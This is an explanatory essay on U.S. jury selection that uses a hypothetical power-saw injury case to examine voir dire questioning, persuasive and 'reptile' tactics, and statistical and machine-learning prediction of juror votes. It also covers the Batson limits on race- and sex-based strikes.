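Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed the draft for Jotwell in 2021, notes that people who opposed paying for pain and suffering were more than twice as likely to find for the defendant, although that opinion does not logically bear on whether the defendant did anything wrong. The draft also classed 42 percent of participants as people who might have trouble following the law. On average they awarded $852,932 less than participants generally, and the minimal questions would not have identified them.

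If judges excused 42 percent of a venire for cause, the Indiana judge who needs fourteen acceptable people to seat a civil jury would have to question about 24 on average, which is manageable. But "might have trouble" is the researchers' classification, and a judge who questioned the same people further might decide that many of them could serve.

There are other reasons for caution. The participants judged the case soon after answering questions about lawsuits, and some may have tried to be consistent, which would make the questions look more predictive than they are. They also read the case alone and did not deliberate. One of the researchers, John Campbell, sells jury studies, mostly to plaintiffs' lawyers, who would welcome more chances to identify prospective jurors hostile to lawsuits. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.6 and 20 percent. The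 experiments tested what courts ask, but not whether it matters who asks, and a judge could read out the same attitude questions.

### Promising to set a bias aside

Suppose a prospective juror in the saw case says she thinks most injury claims are exaggerated. The carpenter's lawyer challenges her for cause. The judge explains that jurors must decide on the evidence and asks whether she can put her opinion aside, a practice lawyers call judicial rehabilitation. She says yes, the challenge fails, and the lawyer must use a strike or accept her.

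Salerno and colleagues tested it by adding a rehabilitation message before the case in a randomly chosen half of the conditions. The message did not reduce the effect of people's existing attitudes on their verdicts or awards, but it led them to report less bias. So a judge who relies on the promise may end up with a juror who is just as biased as before but more confident that she is impartial.

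People may take a promise made under oath to a real judge in a courtroom more seriously than a click on a screen, but nobody should assume that they do. When a venire has people to spare, judges can easily excuse anyone who voices a serious doubt instead of relying on a promise.

### When a question is also an argument

The carpenter's lawyer could ask this:

> "Some people think a tool company should add every safety device it can, even if the tool costs more. Others think buyers should decide how much protection to pay for. Which is closer to your view, and why?"

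Both answers are respectable, so people have little reason to hide what they think. A man who says buyers should decide is probably a bad juror for the carpenter, and his explanation will show how strongly he feels. The question hints that the saw could have been safer, but the jurors will hear that from the start of the trial.

The lawyer could also ask this:

> "If a company could have saved a man's fingers with a ten-dollar guard and decided to keep the money, would any of you have trouble holding it responsible?"

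Hardly anyone will raise a hand, so the lawyer learns almost nothing about whom to strike. But everyone has now heard that the guard cost ten dollars, that it would have worked, and that the manufacturer acted out of greed. The manufacturer may dispute all three claims, and no witness has testified to any of them yet.

Lawyers who persuade through questions rely on several ideas from psychology. One is that people interpret new information in light of what they already believe, so a juror who first hears about a ten-dollar guard may take an engineer's later testimony about design costs as an excuse. Another is that people who state a position in front of others tend to stick to it, so lawyers like to hear jurors agree aloud.

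Lawyers also disclose bad facts early, a tactic psychologists call stealing thunder. Suppose the carpenter had removed the original guard himself. His lawyer might tell prospective jurors so and ask how they feel about it, hoping the fact will do less damage coming from the carpenter's side than from the manufacturer's. The lawyer also learns about their views from the answers, and someone who says "then it's his own fault" gives the lawyer a reason to use a strike.

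Defense lawyers do this too. An article from CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims and lawsuits, recommends "disruptive voir dire" to "shape jurors' cognitive patterns". Among other things, it advises lawyers to introduce ideas that make prospective jurors uncomfortable about awarding excessive damages, so that jurors will later want their verdict to match what they accepted in voir dire.

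Persuading prospective jurors and learning about them often conflict, because a lawyer needs jurors to agree in order to persuade them but learns more when they talk and disagree. Questioning can also reveal a side's supporters to its opponent. If a woman says that companies always put profit before safety, a manufacturer being sued will strike her. Each side therefore tries to expose the jurors who oppose it and keep its supporters quiet. A training paper from AAJ (2010), the national association of plaintiffs' lawyers, concentrates on finding people who are suspicious of plaintiffs or who think that accidents just happen.

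### The reptile method

The most controversial kind of persuasive questioning comes from *Reptile: The 2009 Manual of the Plaintiff's Revolution*, by David Ball, a former theater director, and Don Keenan, a plaintiffs' lawyer. According to Thomson Reuters' *What attorneys need to know about Reptile Theory*, the lawyer first convinces jurors that the defendant is dangerous, and then that they can reduce the danger by awarding a lot of money. Ball and Keenan say this works by alarming a primitive, "reptilian" part of the brain involved in survival.

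In voir dire, the carpenter's lawyer would first ask whether jurors agree that a toolmaker should never needlessly endanger the people who use its tools, a rule that is hard to reject. Once they agreed, the lawyer would ask whether the rule protects everyone in the community. At trial, the lawyer would present the missing guard as a breach of the rule the jurors had accepted, and the defendant as a threat to others in the community.

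Defense lawyers have two good legal objections. Product liability law does not require a saw to be free of danger, so the plaintiff's lawyer's rule may be stricter than the one the judge will give the jury. Courts also generally forbid lawyers from asking jurors to put themselves in the plaintiff's place, and a question about danger to the jurors' own families comes close to doing that.

There is no good evidence on whether the method changes verdicts. Ball and Keenan have pointed to the money won by lawyers who use it. IADC, an association of defense lawyers, puts their claim at nearly $5 billion since 2009, and Claims Journal (2016) reports $6 billion. We can't tell from either total what the same plaintiffs would have won with other questions, and lawyers may save the method for their strongest cases. Higgins, a speaker quoted in Claims Journal, called the theory scientifically disproven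 but effective. Both could be true, because talk about public safety could persuade jurors even if the theory's account of the brain is wrong.

Alarm may not lead jurors to make large awards. In CLM's *The Angry Jury Myth*, consultants report watching thousands of angry mock jurors quickly find a defendant negligent and then award low or moderate damages. The consultants work on the defense side, and their evidence is observation, not an experiment.

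The evidence on persuasive voir dire in general is not much better. An old estimate is that about 70 percent of jurors have made up their minds by the end of a full voir dire, before any witness has spoken. This is hard to reconcile with research finding that trial evidence is the main influence on verdicts. The rehabilitation experiments also give lawyers reason to be modest about their influence. If a promise to be fair doesn't change what people decide, a promise to "hold companies responsible" may not change much either, although a more specific promise could be harder to forget.

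The online method for testing arguments would suit this question well. Researchers could show everyone the same trial of the saw case and vary only the voir dire, with neutral questions in one version, reptile questions in another and no questions in a third. They would also need to test a version in which the manufacturer's lawyer objects, as a competent lawyer would, and the judge tells the jurors to ignore the question.

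### Who controls the questions

Federal judges have most of the control over how prospective jurors are questioned. Under Rule 47 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge in a civil case may ask the questions or let the lawyers do it. A judge who asks the questions must still let the lawyers add their own, or ask the lawyers' questions for them, but only those the judge considers proper. Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure is similar for criminal trials. In 2016 a section of the American Bar Association decided to seek an amendment to the civil rule that would guarantee lawyers a meaningful part in the questioning. The proposal is available from U.S. Courts.

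Many states give lawyers more freedom to question prospective jurors. Rule 47.01 of the Tennessee Rules of Civil Procedure, for example, requires the court to let lawyers question them and, at the start, briefly describe the case without arguing it. The judge still rules on objections and can cut off a question.

### Asking jurors to commit themselves

Even where lawyers ask the questions, they may not ask prospective jurors to commit to a verdict on a set of facts. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals stated this rule with unusual precision in *Standefer v. State* (2001). Jack Standefer's lawyer wanted to ask prospective jurors whether they would presume someone guilty just for refusing a breath test. The trial judge did not allow the question, and the court agreed with the judge, five to four.

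The majority set out a test with two steps.

1. Is it a commitment question? It is if at least one possible answer is that the juror would resolve an issue in the case, or refrain from resolving it, because of a fact in the question.
2. If so, does the question include only the facts needed for a valid challenge for cause? If it doesn't, the question is improper.

Some commitments are therefore allowed, because the law itself demands them of jurors. The opinion works through several examples.

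| What the lawyer asks | Proper? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Could you consider probation in a murder case? | Yes | Jurors must be able to consider every punishment the law provides for the offense |
| Would you presume guilt from a refused breath test alone? | No | The law allows jurors to treat a refusal as evidence of guilt, so a yes would not disqualify anyone |
| Could you convict someone arrested with a crack pipe in a pocket, containing a measurable residue of cocaine? | No | The lawyer may ask whether jurors could follow the law on tiny amounts, but the arrest, pipe and pocket are extra facts |
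| What circumstances would justify the death penalty? | No | The juror would be setting the terms of a future decision |

*Standefer* governs criminal trials in Texas, but its test is useful for sorting the questions in the saw case. The question about the ten-dollar guard fails because it asks people to hold the company responsible on stated facts, and no law obliges them to. The carpenter's lawyer could instead ask whether jurors could consider awarding money for pain if the law allowed it and the evidence supported it. Anyone who could never do so could be challenged for cause, and the question contains no facts about the saw.

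In *Lydia v. State*, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals explained the rule by repeating that such questions serve only to commit jurors before they have heard any evidence. Other states have similar limits. North Carolina lawyers use the term "stake out" questions, which were an issue in *Haarhuis v. Cheek*, a civil suit over a death.

The four dissenters in *Standefer* thought the majority had overlooked peremptory strikes, which a question can help a lawyer choose even when no answer to it would disqualify anyone. Judge Cheryl Johnson's dissent gave the example of asking, in a child abuse case, whether a juror believes that no child would ever lie about abuse. Judge Tom Price pointed out that Texas gave civil litigants more freedom. In 1989 the state's supreme court had held that a couple suing a hospital were entitled to ask prospective jurors about the supposed "lawsuit crisis". Salerno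 and colleagues later found that attitudes of this kind were predictive.

The dissenters had a point about the rule's drawbacks, and the line between proper and improper questions can also be hard to find in practice. In *Barajas v. State*, a later case, the majority rejected a question as too vague. Meyers dissented, objecting that the court had nearly always been concerned with too much detail in its earlier decisions. Improper questions also don't necessarily undo a conviction. TDCAA, an association of Texas prosecutors, explains that an appeal court asks whether the questions substantially affected the verdict or sentence, and may often find that they did no harm. It still warns prosecutors against them, because a lawyer is most likely to seek commitments on the points that matter most.

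### Maryland tries longer questioning

Maryland had one of the narrowest systems in the country. For about 120 years, its courts allowed only questions that might reveal a specific ground for disqualification. In *Maryland's Voir Dire Reform*, Harak and Clarke (2026), two lawyers who favor reform, describe this rule as unlike that of practically every other state. Lawyers had peremptory strikes but could not ask questions just to decide how to use them. Harak and Clarke argue that this pushed some lawyers toward striking jurors on unconstitutional grounds.

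The state's supreme court approved a trial of broader questioning in September 2024, and it began in eight jurisdictions, including Baltimore, in January 2025. The Maryland Judiciary gave the participating judges five options, which they could combine:

- The judge asks extra questions that the lawyers have submitted to help them use their strikes.
- The judge and lawyers speak to each prospective juror individually, including those who stayed silent.
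- The lawyers question the venire directly.
- The prospective jurors complete a questionnaire.
- The lawyers describe the case neutrally before the questioning starts.

The guide advises judges who let lawyers do the questioning to set firm limits on time or the number of questions, prevent "inappropriate advocacy" and review the questions in advance. Advance review is probably the most useful of these protections, because the judge can remove a question like the one about the ten-dollar guard before the venire hears it, rather than having to tell people afterward to forget it.

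Officials collected data on strikes and surveyed judges, lawyers and jurors, both in the pilot trials and in other trials in the same places. The lawyers rated how well voir dire had helped them detect bias. Such ratings can show whether lawyers found the process useful and whether it took too long, but lawyers can't report biases that nobody noticed. To measure those biases, the state would have to ask jurors about their attitudes after the trial and check how many of the strongest opinions voir dire had missed.

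The Supreme Court of Maryland's *Rules Order* (2025) moved the pilot rule's end date from January to July 2026 to leave time for analysis. In March 2026, Chief Justice Matthew Fader said the yearlong pilot had finished and results were forthcoming, according to Maryland Judiciary minutes. The Daily Record's *The ethics of jury selection* (2025) describes the permanent change under consideration, which would let lawyers statewide seek information just to guide their peremptory strikes.

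## Predicting how jurors will vote

By the end of voir dire, the carpenter's lawyers have the prospective jurors' answers and can strike three people. The jury consultant has to predict how each person would vote, so that the lawyers remove the three most likely to vote against their client. Predictions based on answers to well-chosen questions are better than guessing, but they are wrong about many individuals. They are most likely to change the verdict when the case is close and the other side can't predict equally well.

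### From answers to a strike list

Consultants who use statistics usually work in four steps.

1. Before trial, they survey a few hundred residents of the district or recruit mock jurors online. Each person answers questions about background and opinions, reads or watches a short version of the case and gives a verdict.
2. An analyst fits a model to the results. In the simplest kind, this means finding the weight for each answer that best reproduces the verdicts.
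3. In court, the consultant enters the real prospective jurors' answers and gets a score for each person, such as the probability of a vote for the carpenter.
4. The consultant ranks the people by score, and the lawyers strike from the unfavorable end.

Suppose the survey in the saw case asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree with two statements: that injured people are too quick to sue (*a*), and that a company has done enough if its product meets government standards (*b*). Logistic regression, a common type of model, might give the probability of a vote for the carpenter as 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 3 − 0.6*a* − 0.4*b*. With these invented weights, four prospective jurors would score as follows.

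| Prospective juror | Too quick to sue | Standards are enough | Probability of a vote for the carpenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 5 | 4 | 17% |
| No. 9 | 4 | 4 | 27% |
| No. 2 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| No. 7 | 2 | 2 | 73% |

The carpenter's lawyers would strike No. 4 first and then No. 9, while the manufacturer's would start with No. 7. Lawyers rarely follow such a list mechanically. If the judge replaces each struck juror with someone new, a lawyer may keep a mildly hostile person for fear of getting a worse one after running out of strikes.

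Many consultants also adjust their predictions after watching people in court. Pacific Standard's *The Unscientific Science of Jury Selection* reports that Jo-Ellan Dimitrius, who worked on O.J. Simpson's trial, has written that intuition always played a major part in her work. The article also cites a review of more than 200 studies of lie detection, in which people correctly identified 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths, little better than chance. Detecting lies is different from predicting verdicts, but a consultant should still have a better reason than a facial expression to overrule a well-tested score.

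### Background or attitudes?

In early cases such as Harrisburg, lawyers used background characteristics they could easily learn in court to infer attitudes they couldn't ask about. This works only if background predicts attitudes and attitudes predict verdicts.

Researchers usually report how much of the variation in verdicts a characteristic explains, from 0 percent (no help) to 100 percent (perfect prediction). Small percentages can be more useful than they look. If verdicts split evenly and half the population has a characteristic that explains 4 percent of the variation, a lawyer can use it to predict 60 percent of votes correctly, compared with 50 percent by guessing. If the characteristic explains 20 percent, the lawyer can predict about 72 percent correctly.

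In *The Objective Reality of Evidence and the Utility of Systematic Jury Selection*, Hepburn (1980) tested both connections. Interviewers visited 305 registered voters in St. Louis County, Missouri, where the courts chose jurors from the voter list. Each person answered questions about their background and attitudes, read a six-page summary based on a real murder trial, and gave a verdict. The defendant was a young Black man charged over the death of a police officer, and the defense argued that the police had conspired against him.

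Nine background characteristics together explained 9 percent of the variation in attitudes toward the police, 15 percent in attitudes toward punishment, and 8 percent in verdicts. Only age and military service were reliably related to the verdict. Race was related to attitudes toward the police but not reliably to verdicts, so a lawyer who struck prospective jurors by race, which the law now forbids, would have gained little.

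Attitudes predicted verdicts better. The scales for attitudes toward the police and toward punishment each correlated at about 0.3 with the verdict. Hepburn's figures imply that the two scales together explained about 15 percent of the variation in verdicts.

Hepburn also asked people how strong they found each side's evidence. A model that included these ratings explained 54 percent of the variation in verdicts, and the two attitude scales then contributed less than 2 percent. But people who trusted the police also rated the prosecution's evidence as stronger, so attitudes seem to influence the verdict by affecting how people judge the evidence. Attitudes may still help a lawyer decide whom to strike, because the lawyer can't know before the trial how someone will rate the testimony, but may be able to ask about the police. The ratings probably look more important than they are, because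 people gave them after their verdicts and may have adjusted them to match.

Support for the death penalty is the attitude with the longest record of research. Ellsworth (2003), in *Some Steps Between Attitudes and Verdicts*, counts more than a dozen studies over thirty years, and in every one, people who did not oppose the death penalty were more likely to convict. The effect is small, typically explaining about 4 percent of the variation. Ellsworth compares it to using a baseball player's batting average to predict whether he will get a hit in one at-bat. The effect also depends on the crime. Some evidence suggests that death penalty supporters are more lenient than opponents toward drunk drivers.

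Low figures like these led some researchers to conclude that the evidence decides nearly everything. Ellsworth objects that jurors who sit through the same trial usually disagree on their first vote, so differences between them must matter. But those differences may be impossible to discover in voir dire. No questionnaire could predict that one juror will sleep badly and miss an afternoon's testimony, or that a conversation at home will change how another sees the case.

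Consultants have moved toward relying on jurors' attitudes, as the research suggests. One, writing in The Jury Expert, describes a juror profile as containing some demographics and experiences, "but mostly attitudes". In the experiments on longer questioning, attitudes predicted verdicts and demographics did not. Questions about the issues in the case have the best record of predicting verdicts, but they are also the ones a judge is most likely to limit.

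### How well lawyers do on their own

A consultant is worth paying only if the lawyers would have chosen worse strikes without one. Nobody can check this in an ordinary trial, because the jurors the lawyers strike go home. For *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (1978), Zeisel and Diamond got three federal judges in Illinois to invite struck jurors to stay. In 12 criminal trials, 85 of them watched from the front row of the public seats, voted by secret ballot and then deliberated. The judges had announced the strikes without saying which side made them, so that nobody would hold a grudge against that side.

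Zeisel and Diamond then reconstructed the jury that would have sat without strikes, which was the first 12 people to survive the challenges for cause. They combined the struck jurors' votes with the estimated votes of the real jurors who would also have been on it. They then estimated the chance of conviction from this combined first vote, using the record of first votes and verdicts in the Chicago Jury Project's 225 trials.

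The strikes made little difference in seven trials, but in the other five they lowered the chance of conviction by 13 to 72 percentage points. The largest change was in the trial of a politician accused of extortion and tax evasion. Without strikes, about 67 percent of the jurors would have voted to convict at first, which meant an 84 percent chance of conviction. On the real jury only 33 percent did, and it acquitted him. The judges, who did not know about these calculations, disagreed with five of the six acquittals in the experiment, all in the five trials where strikes had lowered the chance of conviction by at least 13 points.

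The researchers also scored each lawyer's strikes from −100 (the worst possible) to +100 (the best possible), with 0 meaning that the strikes left the balance of opinion unchanged. Defense lawyers averaged +17.0 and prosecutors −0.5, so prosecutors on average did about as well as if they had struck jurors at random. Individual scores ranged from −62 to +62. In the politician's trial, the defense scored +19 and the prosecutor −61, so the prosecutor had helped the defense by removing people who would have convicted.

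The 12 trials were not a random sample, and the researchers usually knew how a real jury's first vote had split but not how each juror had voted. The struck jurors also knew that their votes would send nobody to prison, which may matter a good deal. A third group in the same courtrooms, chosen at random from people the lawyers had never questioned, voted to convict 80 percent of the time, against 64 percent for the real and struck jurors combined. Zeisel and Diamond argue that the struck jurors did not share this harshness, because they voted to convict only slightly more often than the real jurors (66 percent against 61 percent), even though the defense had made most of the strikes and aimed them at people likely to convict.

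The lawyers' erratic scores suggest there was room for a consultant to help. But the lawyers had little information, because the judges asked the questions, mostly about jobs, families and connections to the case. A consultant working from the same answers might not have done much better.

### Testing the statistical method

Horowitz (1980), in *Juror Selection*, compared statistical jury selection with lawyers' usual methods. Forty-eight law students played the lawyers. Some learned the usual methods, and the others learned to use statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their verdicts. Each student received a written summary of one of four criminal cases, then questioned prospective jurors and chose those they thought most likely to acquit. The jurors, 69 people from evening courses at the University of Toledo, then heard a recording of the case and each decided how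 guilty the defendant was.

The statistical method predicted jurors' responses better than the conventional method when the relationships were strong, and worse when they were weak or absent. Over all four cases, it had no advantage. Only about six students used each method on each case, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest overall benefit. Still, the pattern makes sense, because lawyers who trust a formula may ignore useful things they hear, which is a mistake if the formula has no predictive value.

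Statistics can help lawyers choose jurors only in cases where people's characteristics predict their verdicts. Shari Seidman Diamond's 1990 review, *Scientific Jury Selection: What Social Scientists Know and Do Not Know*, reported that nobody had found a way to identify those cases, or a profile of a good juror for either side that worked from one case to the next. Diamond credited the method with modest success and with making lawyers and clients feel more confident. A survey about the particular case can help consultants judge whether statistics will be useful in it. If none of the questions predicts the verdicts of several hundred people who heard a summary of the case, the consultant has no statistical basis for ranking the prospective jurors.

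Two decades later the evidence had not improved much. Lieberman (2011), in *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection: Still Murky after 30 years*, concluded that the method might have some use but that flaws in the research ruled out a clear answer. The psychologist Neil Kressel, coauthor of a book on jury consulting, answered "Not very well" when Pacific Standard asked how well the method works.

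### Consultants against machine learning

*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often professional consultants are right about individual jurors, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers recruited 410 mock jurors online for a wrongful-termination case, in which a former employee sues over being fired. Each person filled in a questionnaire about their background, experience and opinions, read a summary of the case with both sides' arguments, and then chose the plaintiff, the defense or neither.

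Three professional jury consultants read the questionnaires and the case materials and labeled each person as leaning toward the plaintiff or the defense. They did not see the verdicts or each other's labels. The majority label counted as their joint prediction.

Murthy and colleagues trained two standard types of model on the answers and verdicts of 273 mock jurors. The first, a random forest, builds many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of their answers, and combines the trees' predictions. The second, nearest neighbors, finds the people in the training data whose answers are most like a new person's and predicts the verdict most of them gave. The researchers then compared the models with the consultants on the other 137 people, whose verdicts they had not used in training.

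| Method | Correct, of 137 | Accuracy | Correct, of 78 plaintiff votes | Correct, of 59 defense votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "plaintiff" | 78 | 56.9% | 78 | 0 |
| Three consultants | 95 | 69.3% | 59 | 36 |
| Nearest neighbors | 109 | 79.6% | 69 | 40 |
| Random forest | 112 | 81.8% | 67 | 45 |

The paper gives percentages, from which the counts can be calculated. The consultants identified 75.6 percent of the plaintiff votes (their recall), and 72.0 percent of the people they labeled as leaning toward the plaintiff voted that way (their precision). Together with the models' figures, these percentages imply that there were 78 plaintiff votes.

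The consultants should therefore be judged against a baseline of 57 percent, not 50. They beat it by about 12 points, and the random forest beat them by about 12 more. When the forest and the consultants disagreed, the forest was right 21 times and the consultants four times. The 95 percent confidence interval for the forest's advantage over them runs from about 6 to 20 points. The consultants' labels explained roughly 14 percent of the variation, and the forest's explained 39 percent.

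Attitudes accounted for nearly all of the models' accuracy. The strongest predictor was whether people agreed that diversity initiatives unfairly advantage certain groups. The 14 most useful items were all about opinions, including one on race in hiring that the researchers had misclassified as demographic. Adding race and gender did not change the accuracy of either model. With a random half of the attitude questions, the models still averaged 71 to 72 percent accuracy, slightly better than the consultants did with the full questionnaire.

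The models had learned from 273 verdicts in the same case, while the consultants had to rely on their experience of other cases. Murthy and colleagues nevertheless say that both had identical information. A fairer test would show the consultants those verdicts first, which might close some of the gap. The difference matters less to a client, who can buy the data. Plaintiffs' lawyers report a price of less than $60 per mock juror, so 273 people would cost under $16,400.

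Some of the questions also made prediction easier than it would be in many courtrooms. One of the best predictors was a question about which side would have a harder time convincing the person in an employment discrimination case, which is close to asking for the verdict. A judge might not allow that question, and people might answer it less frankly with a judge present.

The experiment has other limits. It used a single case, and several of the best questions were about race and discrimination, on which many people have firm views. The mock jurors came from an online platform, read a summary instead of watching a trial, and never deliberated. The researchers say they excluded people who chose "neither", yet the 273 and the 137 add up to all 410. If they removed the undecided people before arriving at the total of 410, the test left out those whose votes are probably hardest to predict.

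The paper looks unfinished in places. Its abstract gives the number of mock jurors as "N", and one passage refers to an "Appendix X". Some of its references need checking against the originals. One entry credits a 2006 article to Richard Seltzer but gives it the title of Diamond's 1990 review, which appeared in the same journal. Another lists a 2004 article by Len Lecci and two coauthors, although Lecci published an article on jury selection that year with a different title and different coauthors, in a different journal. The accuracy figures are at least consistent with one another. Murthy and colleagues promise to release their data and code on publication, which would let others check the results and determine who was excluded.

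Consultants could collect this kind of evidence in their ordinary work. In *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science*, Heise and Heise (2026) think that private contracts are the best way to make consultants' research more transparent, and that law schools should train lawyers to be better customers. A contract could require the consultant to predict each mock juror's verdict and to report the score beside the score from guessing the same verdict for every juror. This would cost almost nothing, because the client is already paying for the mock jurors.

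### What a better prediction is worth

Suppose 12 prospective jurors remain in the saw case after the challenges for cause, and six would vote for the carpenter and six for the manufacturer. The manufacturer strikes three people it has labeled as leaning toward the carpenter, and for now the carpenter strikes nobody. If each label is right with probability *p*, the manufacturer removes 3*p* of the carpenter's supporters on average. Their expected share of the remaining nine is (6 − 3*p*)/9.

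The carpenter keeps a majority of the nine only if at least two of the three strikes remove the wrong people. The last column gives the chance of that, assuming one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

| How the manufacturer chooses | Probability that a label is right | Carpenter's expected share | Chance that he keeps a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50.0% | 50% |
| About as well as the consultants | 69% | 43.7% | 23% |
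| As well as the random forest | 81.8% | 39.4% | 9% |

Replacing the consultants with the forest removes, on average, only about 0.4 more of the carpenter's supporters. This has a large effect on which side has the majority because the example starts with an exact tie, so a single person can put one side ahead.

Overall accuracy is only a rough guide to the quality of strikes. Lawyers strike the people with the most extreme scores, and a good model should be right about them more often than about people in the middle. But the judge may already have excused the most obvious opponents for cause.

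The carpenter can also strike three people. If both sides are equally accurate and never choose the same person, each is expected to remove as many of its opponent's supporters as the other does. The expected split among the remaining six is therefore three to three, the same as if both had struck at random. If the manufacturer has the forest's accuracy and the carpenter's consultant is right 69 percent of the time, the carpenter's expected share is 43.6 percent. The manufacturer then gains about as much as it did with 69 percent accuracy against an opponent who struck nobody.

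In the 277 civil trials analyzed in *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), the use of strikes was related to jurors' race and ethnicity, but the two sides' strikes offset each other and did not change the overall racial and ethnic makeup of the juries. Jury size had a much larger effect on minority representation.

When both sides are equally skilled, the side with more strikes still has an advantage. In federal felony trials, the defense gets ten strikes and the prosecution gets six. Zeisel and Diamond considered a pool of 28 prospective jurors, evenly divided between conviction and acquittal, in which both sides used every strike perfectly. They calculated that only four of the 12 remaining jurors would vote to convict at first, and that the chance of conviction would fall from 45 percent to 10 percent.

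Even if the two sides' strikes cancel out on average, they may still remove the most extreme people on each side and leave what the legal scholar Roger Allan Ford calls the "moderate middle". But lawyers would have to know who the extreme people are, and the scores from Illinois suggest they often don't.

### Why a different jury may reach the same verdict

Three strikes can reverse only a narrow majority. If eight of the 12 prospective jurors favor the carpenter instead, and the manufacturer strikes three of them, five of the remaining nine are still on his side. With nine supporters at the start, he would keep six.

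The same holds for the first vote in the jury room. The 225 criminal trials that Zeisel and Diamond used for their estimates ended as follows.

| Guilty votes on the first ballot | Convicted | Jury could not agree | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 to 5 | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| 6 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 to 11 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 12 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On the curve the researchers drew from these results, a drop from ten guilty votes to eight lowers the chance of conviction from 94 to 84 percent. A drop from seven to five lowers it from about 70 to 23 percent. Removing two hostile jurors therefore helps a defendant far more when the jury is closely divided.

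In two of the 12 Illinois trials, one side used its strikes noticeably better than the other, but this barely changed the chance of conviction. The evidence was so strong that at most two of the prospective jurors in each trial would have voted to acquit. Even if the prosecution had used its strikes terribly, at least ten jurors would have voted to convict.

A mock jury can give a client a rough idea of whether its case is close. If 80 percent of mock jurors favor the carpenter, the manufacturer probably has more to gain from a settlement than from a better strike list. If it goes to trial anyway, its strikes may still affect the damages, because jurors who agree that the saw was defective can disagree widely about how much to award.

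## Legal limits on striking jurors

A lawyer does not have to explain a peremptory strike unless the other side objects that it is discriminatory. The judge must then decide whether the lawyer removed someone because of race or sex. That motive is hard to prove, and may be even harder to prove when a computer program recommended the strike. Two states have therefore made the lawyer's intent less important, and some jurisdictions have abolished peremptory strikes.

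### *Batson* applied to one strike

When James Batson, a Black man, stood trial for burglary in Kentucky, the prosecutor struck all four Black people in the jury pool. The trial judge remarked that the parties could "strike anybody they want to", and an all-white jury convicted Batson. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids prosecutors to strike people because of their race. Before that, a defendant in practice had to prove that prosecutors had excluded Black jurors in case after case. *Batson* let defendants rely on only the strikes in their own trial.

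The rule now covers civil suits too, so it would apply to the saw case. Suppose the carpenter is Black, as are three of the fourteen prospective jurors who remain after the challenges for cause. The manufacturer uses two of its three strikes on Black prospective jurors, including No. 7, whose answers suggested she would favor the carpenter. The carpenter's lawyer objects, and the judge considers the objection in three steps.

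1. **A first showing of discrimination.** The carpenter's lawyer must point to facts that suggest race was the reason. Here, two of the three strikes removed Black people, and the manufacturer's lawyer had asked No. 7 six questions about lawsuits but asked the white prospective jurors hardly any.
2. **A neutral reason.** The manufacturer's lawyer must now explain the strike, and replies that No. 7 disagreed with the statement that injured people are too quick to sue. The reason can be much weaker than a challenge for cause would need. But the lawyer can't answer that No. 7 would probably side with the carpenter because both are Black, or just insist that the strike was made in good faith.
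3. **A finding on pretext.** The carpenter's lawyer points out that No. 11, a white man, gave the same answer and is still there. The judge decides whether the stated reason was the real one. The carpenter wins if purposeful discrimination is more likely than not, and the judge can then refuse the strike and seat No. 7.

Lawyers can easily give a neutral reason for a strike. In *The Evolving Debate Over Batson's Procedures for Peremptory Challenges*, the National Association of Attorneys General describes *Purkett v. Elem*, in which a prosecutor justified striking two men by citing their facial hair and one man's long, unkempt curls. The Supreme Court accepted this as neutral because beards and long hair aren't specific to any race. A judge can still reject a silly reason as a pretext, and under later decisions judges should consider how plausible the reason is and whether it fits an accepted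 trial strategy. Most disputes therefore depend on whether the judge believes the lawyer.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result in *Batson* but, according to U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*, thought prosecutors could still discriminate as long as they were not blatant about it. He wanted to end peremptory challenges in criminal trials.

The Supreme Court extended the rule in four decisions over the next eight years.

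| Decision | What it added |
|---|---|
| *Powers v. Ohio* (1991) | A defendant can object even if the struck juror is of another race |
| *Edmonson v. Leesville Concrete* (1991) | The rule binds private parties in civil suits |
| *Georgia v. McCollum* (1992) | The rule binds criminal defendants |
| *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) | Lawyers may not strike people because of their sex |

These extensions make sense because *Batson* protects the prospective juror as well as the defendant. A person struck because of race loses the chance to serve, whichever side made the strike.

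For the same reason, lawyers can't defend a racial strike by arguing that race predicts votes. Ethics Alarms' *The ABA Doubles Down On An Unethical SCOTUS Ruling* (2025), a blog post critical of *Batson*, argues that a lawyer with competent research showing that a group tends to be biased against the client should be free to strike its members. A consultant who cared only about accuracy would recommend the same. *Batson* forbids striking jurors by race because the Constitution does not let a lawyer treat someone's race as evidence of how that person will judge a case. Obeying the rule may put a client at very little disadvantage, since race and gender added nothing to the accuracy of the machine-learning models that outperformed consultants.

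Equally skilled opponents may cancel out each other's strikes on average, but race-based strikes do not cancel out when one group is much smaller, even if both sides are equally free to discriminate. Black people are about 12 percent of the U.S. population, or roughly four people in a venire of 36. A federal prosecutor with six strikes could remove all four, while a Black defendant with ten strikes would still leave 22 of the other 32.

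### Proving a pretext

The same lead prosecutor tried Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for the murder of four people at a furniture store in Mississippi. The first three convictions were reversed on appeal, and the next two juries could not agree. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction from the sixth trial because of how the prosecutor had chosen the jury.

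The prosecution had struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have struck. That total excludes the fifth trial, because nobody had a record of the prospective jurors' race. At the sixth trial, the prosecution used five of its six strikes on Black people. It asked five Black prospective jurors 145 questions, an average of 29 each, and asked the 11 white jurors 12 questions in total.

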